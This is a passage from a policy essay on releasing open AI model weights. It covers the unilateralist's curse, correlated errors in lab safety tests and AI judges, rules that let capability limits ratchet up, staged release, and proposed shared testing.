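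Another objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have suppressed dissent too much for other reasons. Neither reply fully answers the objection, but the objection is weaker for releasing weights than for most acts of defiance, because nobody can withdraw a release that turns out badly.

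Letting every lab or government veto every release would not help either. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one party can block an action. If ten independent reviewers each had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, a rule requiring unanimity would block it 65% of the time. A majority vote would make both errors rare. If each reviewer also had a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, six or more would approve it only about once in 7,000 cases.

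Competing labs are unlikely to vote on each other's products, but scientists have made similar collective decisions. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health then made its own version of the guidelines a condition of its grants. So the most famous success of a cautious research norm was soon backed by grant conditions, and the scientists it covered mostly depended on public funds.

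### When labs make the same mistakes

The 65% figure assumes that the labs' errors are independent, but the labs read the same research, hire from the same universities and use many of the same tests. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrongful release would be 10%, though when it happened every lab would publish. If they instead followed one shared assessment half the time, with the same 10% error rate, and judged separately the other half, the chance that at least one would wrongly publish would be 38%.

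Shared errors between labs therefore make a mistake by just one lab less likely, but a lab is more likely to make a mistake when its own checks share errors. The easiest way to cut a lab's chance of error from 10% to 1% is to add a second check that also misses one dangerous model in ten, and to publish only models that pass both. This works only if the two checks tend to miss different models, because a second check that misses the same ones adds very little.

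Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculated how large this burden can be in an example with a hundred unacceptable models for every acceptable one. Each test passes an unacceptable model 30% of the time and fails an acceptable one 5% of the time. The aim is for 99% of the models that pass every test to be acceptable.

| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Acceptable models that pass |
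|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The figures come from a mathematical model, not from real release decisions, and a lab rarely chooses among a hundred bad AI models. But the figures suggest that a few different tests are much more useful than many similar ones.

Testers who rely on AI models to judge the results may be especially likely to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting is different from assessing a weapon risk, and those models are old. Still, a lab that uses three AI models to judge whether a release is safe may be getting little more than one independent judgment. Cheaper shared testing should therefore involve several evaluators with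 different methods, not a single standard test.

### A limit that any lab can raise

The curse matters more if one lab's mistake changes what the others may release. DeepSeek's policy lets it publish a model after a standard assessment if the model is weaker than the best one already available to download. Suppose every lab but one adopted this rule. The strongest public model scores 50 on a test of cyberattack skills, and careful researchers think anything above 70 is dangerous. If the remaining lab publishes a model that scores 80, all the others may publish models scoring up to 79 after only the standard assessment.

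The limit can also rise gradually without any reckless release. OpenAI warned in its gpt-oss study that comparisons between models can be uncertain by several percentage points. If a lab can publish a model two points stronger than the last and honestly report that the two look the same, ten such releases would raise the limit by 20 points. OpenAI therefore recommended considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

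Defenders of the relative rule can fairly argue that once the model that scores 80 is public, someone planning an attack will use that one, so withholding a model that scores 75 protects almost nobody. Withholding it would also punish careful labs by sending their users to the careless one, and some labs will stop following a rule that does this.

The reply is strongest when the weaker model is no easier to use. A model that scores 75 but runs on a laptop could be more dangerous than one that scores 80 and needs a room full of servers. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab considers it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities. The reply also covers only one release at a time, while Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. And if careful labs always follow, a lab that wants to publish something dangerous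 only has to wait for somebody else to go first.

A better rule would keep the comparison but add a ceiling for the worst dangers, which no rival's release could raise. Labs could publish whatever adds little to the existing risk, unless it exceeds the ceiling. In that case they would withhold the weights even if a similar model was available, and accept that this might achieve little at first. Tse and colleagues would let the acceptable level depend on how well society can defend itself at the time, so the ceiling need not be permanent.

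Labs can also avoid raising the limit in the most dangerous areas. 赵 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently said they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If that works, they can publish a stronger general model without raising the limit on cyberattack skills under DeepSeek's rule.

### Keeping the benefits of openness

Caution also has drawbacks, and a policy that ignores them will not persuade researchers who believe in openness. Outsiders who have the weights can check a company's claims and study how a model works internally, and some of this is impossible through an API. Defenders can run the model on their own computers, adapt it and keep confidential data there. Open weights also reduce the power of the few companies that could otherwise decide who uses advanced AI and on what terms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that these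 benefits are hard to measure and that many people lack the computers and data to make full use of an open model. It adds that people's views on openness depend largely on whether they care most about research, security or the distribution of power.

Staged release can preserve much of the first two benefits. Selected researchers can receive the full weights under contract, and defenders can use a hosted version before everybody else. Zhipu did something like this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then Zhipu widened access and opened its API, publishing the full weights only after it finished its safety evaluations. This is a useful precedent because Zhipu earns most of its revenue from its API and platform, and selling hosted access during testing can make a delay profitable.

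The distribution of power is harder to preserve, because somebody has to choose who gets access at each stage. A lab could favour its friends and customers, or find reasons never to reach the last stage. The security researchers' deadline would partly address this. The lab would announce a publication date at the start and could miss it only if it named a specific test result and said what would have to change. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that release decisions should rest on "concrete, testable safety criteria". It also argues that a model that cannot be released safely should not be released at all, so a deadline must not force a dangerous release.

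The stages also have to be short. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. A six-month stage would roughly double that gap, and defenders who need their own copy of a model would face attackers with much newer tools. Two or three months seems more reasonable for most models, with longer delays for those that fail a test.

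### Measures that make sense under all three explanations

Some measures would work under either explanation, though for different reasons, so people can act on them without first settling why labs publish weights. The most promising is to expect every lab to publish the results of a worst-case fine-tuning test, checked by an outside evaluator, before it releases the weights of a powerful model. Researchers who care about misuse could cite the results when arguing about a release. Companies would have a commercial reason to comply if large customers and hosting platforms asked for the results. Job candidates could use them to compare employers, and staff could object when a result was missing. Governments or foundations could pay for testing at smaller labs, which might otherwise skip it to save money.

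A short early-access stage with a set date for publishing the weights also fits all three explanations. It asks supporters of openness only to wait, so a lab should lose few recruits over it. The lab can sell hosted access in the meantime, and the date limits how long it can use safety as an excuse to keep a profitable model closed.

A fixed ceiling on the worst dangers is harder to achieve. Researchers might support it, but a company would lose money whenever a rival ignored it, and staff might leave for that rival. The ceiling probably needs support from governments, including those of both the United States and China, because a rule in one country would leave labs in the other free to publish. Hedlin thinks the two countries would agree more easily if both had leading open-weight models, because each would then give up something comparable.
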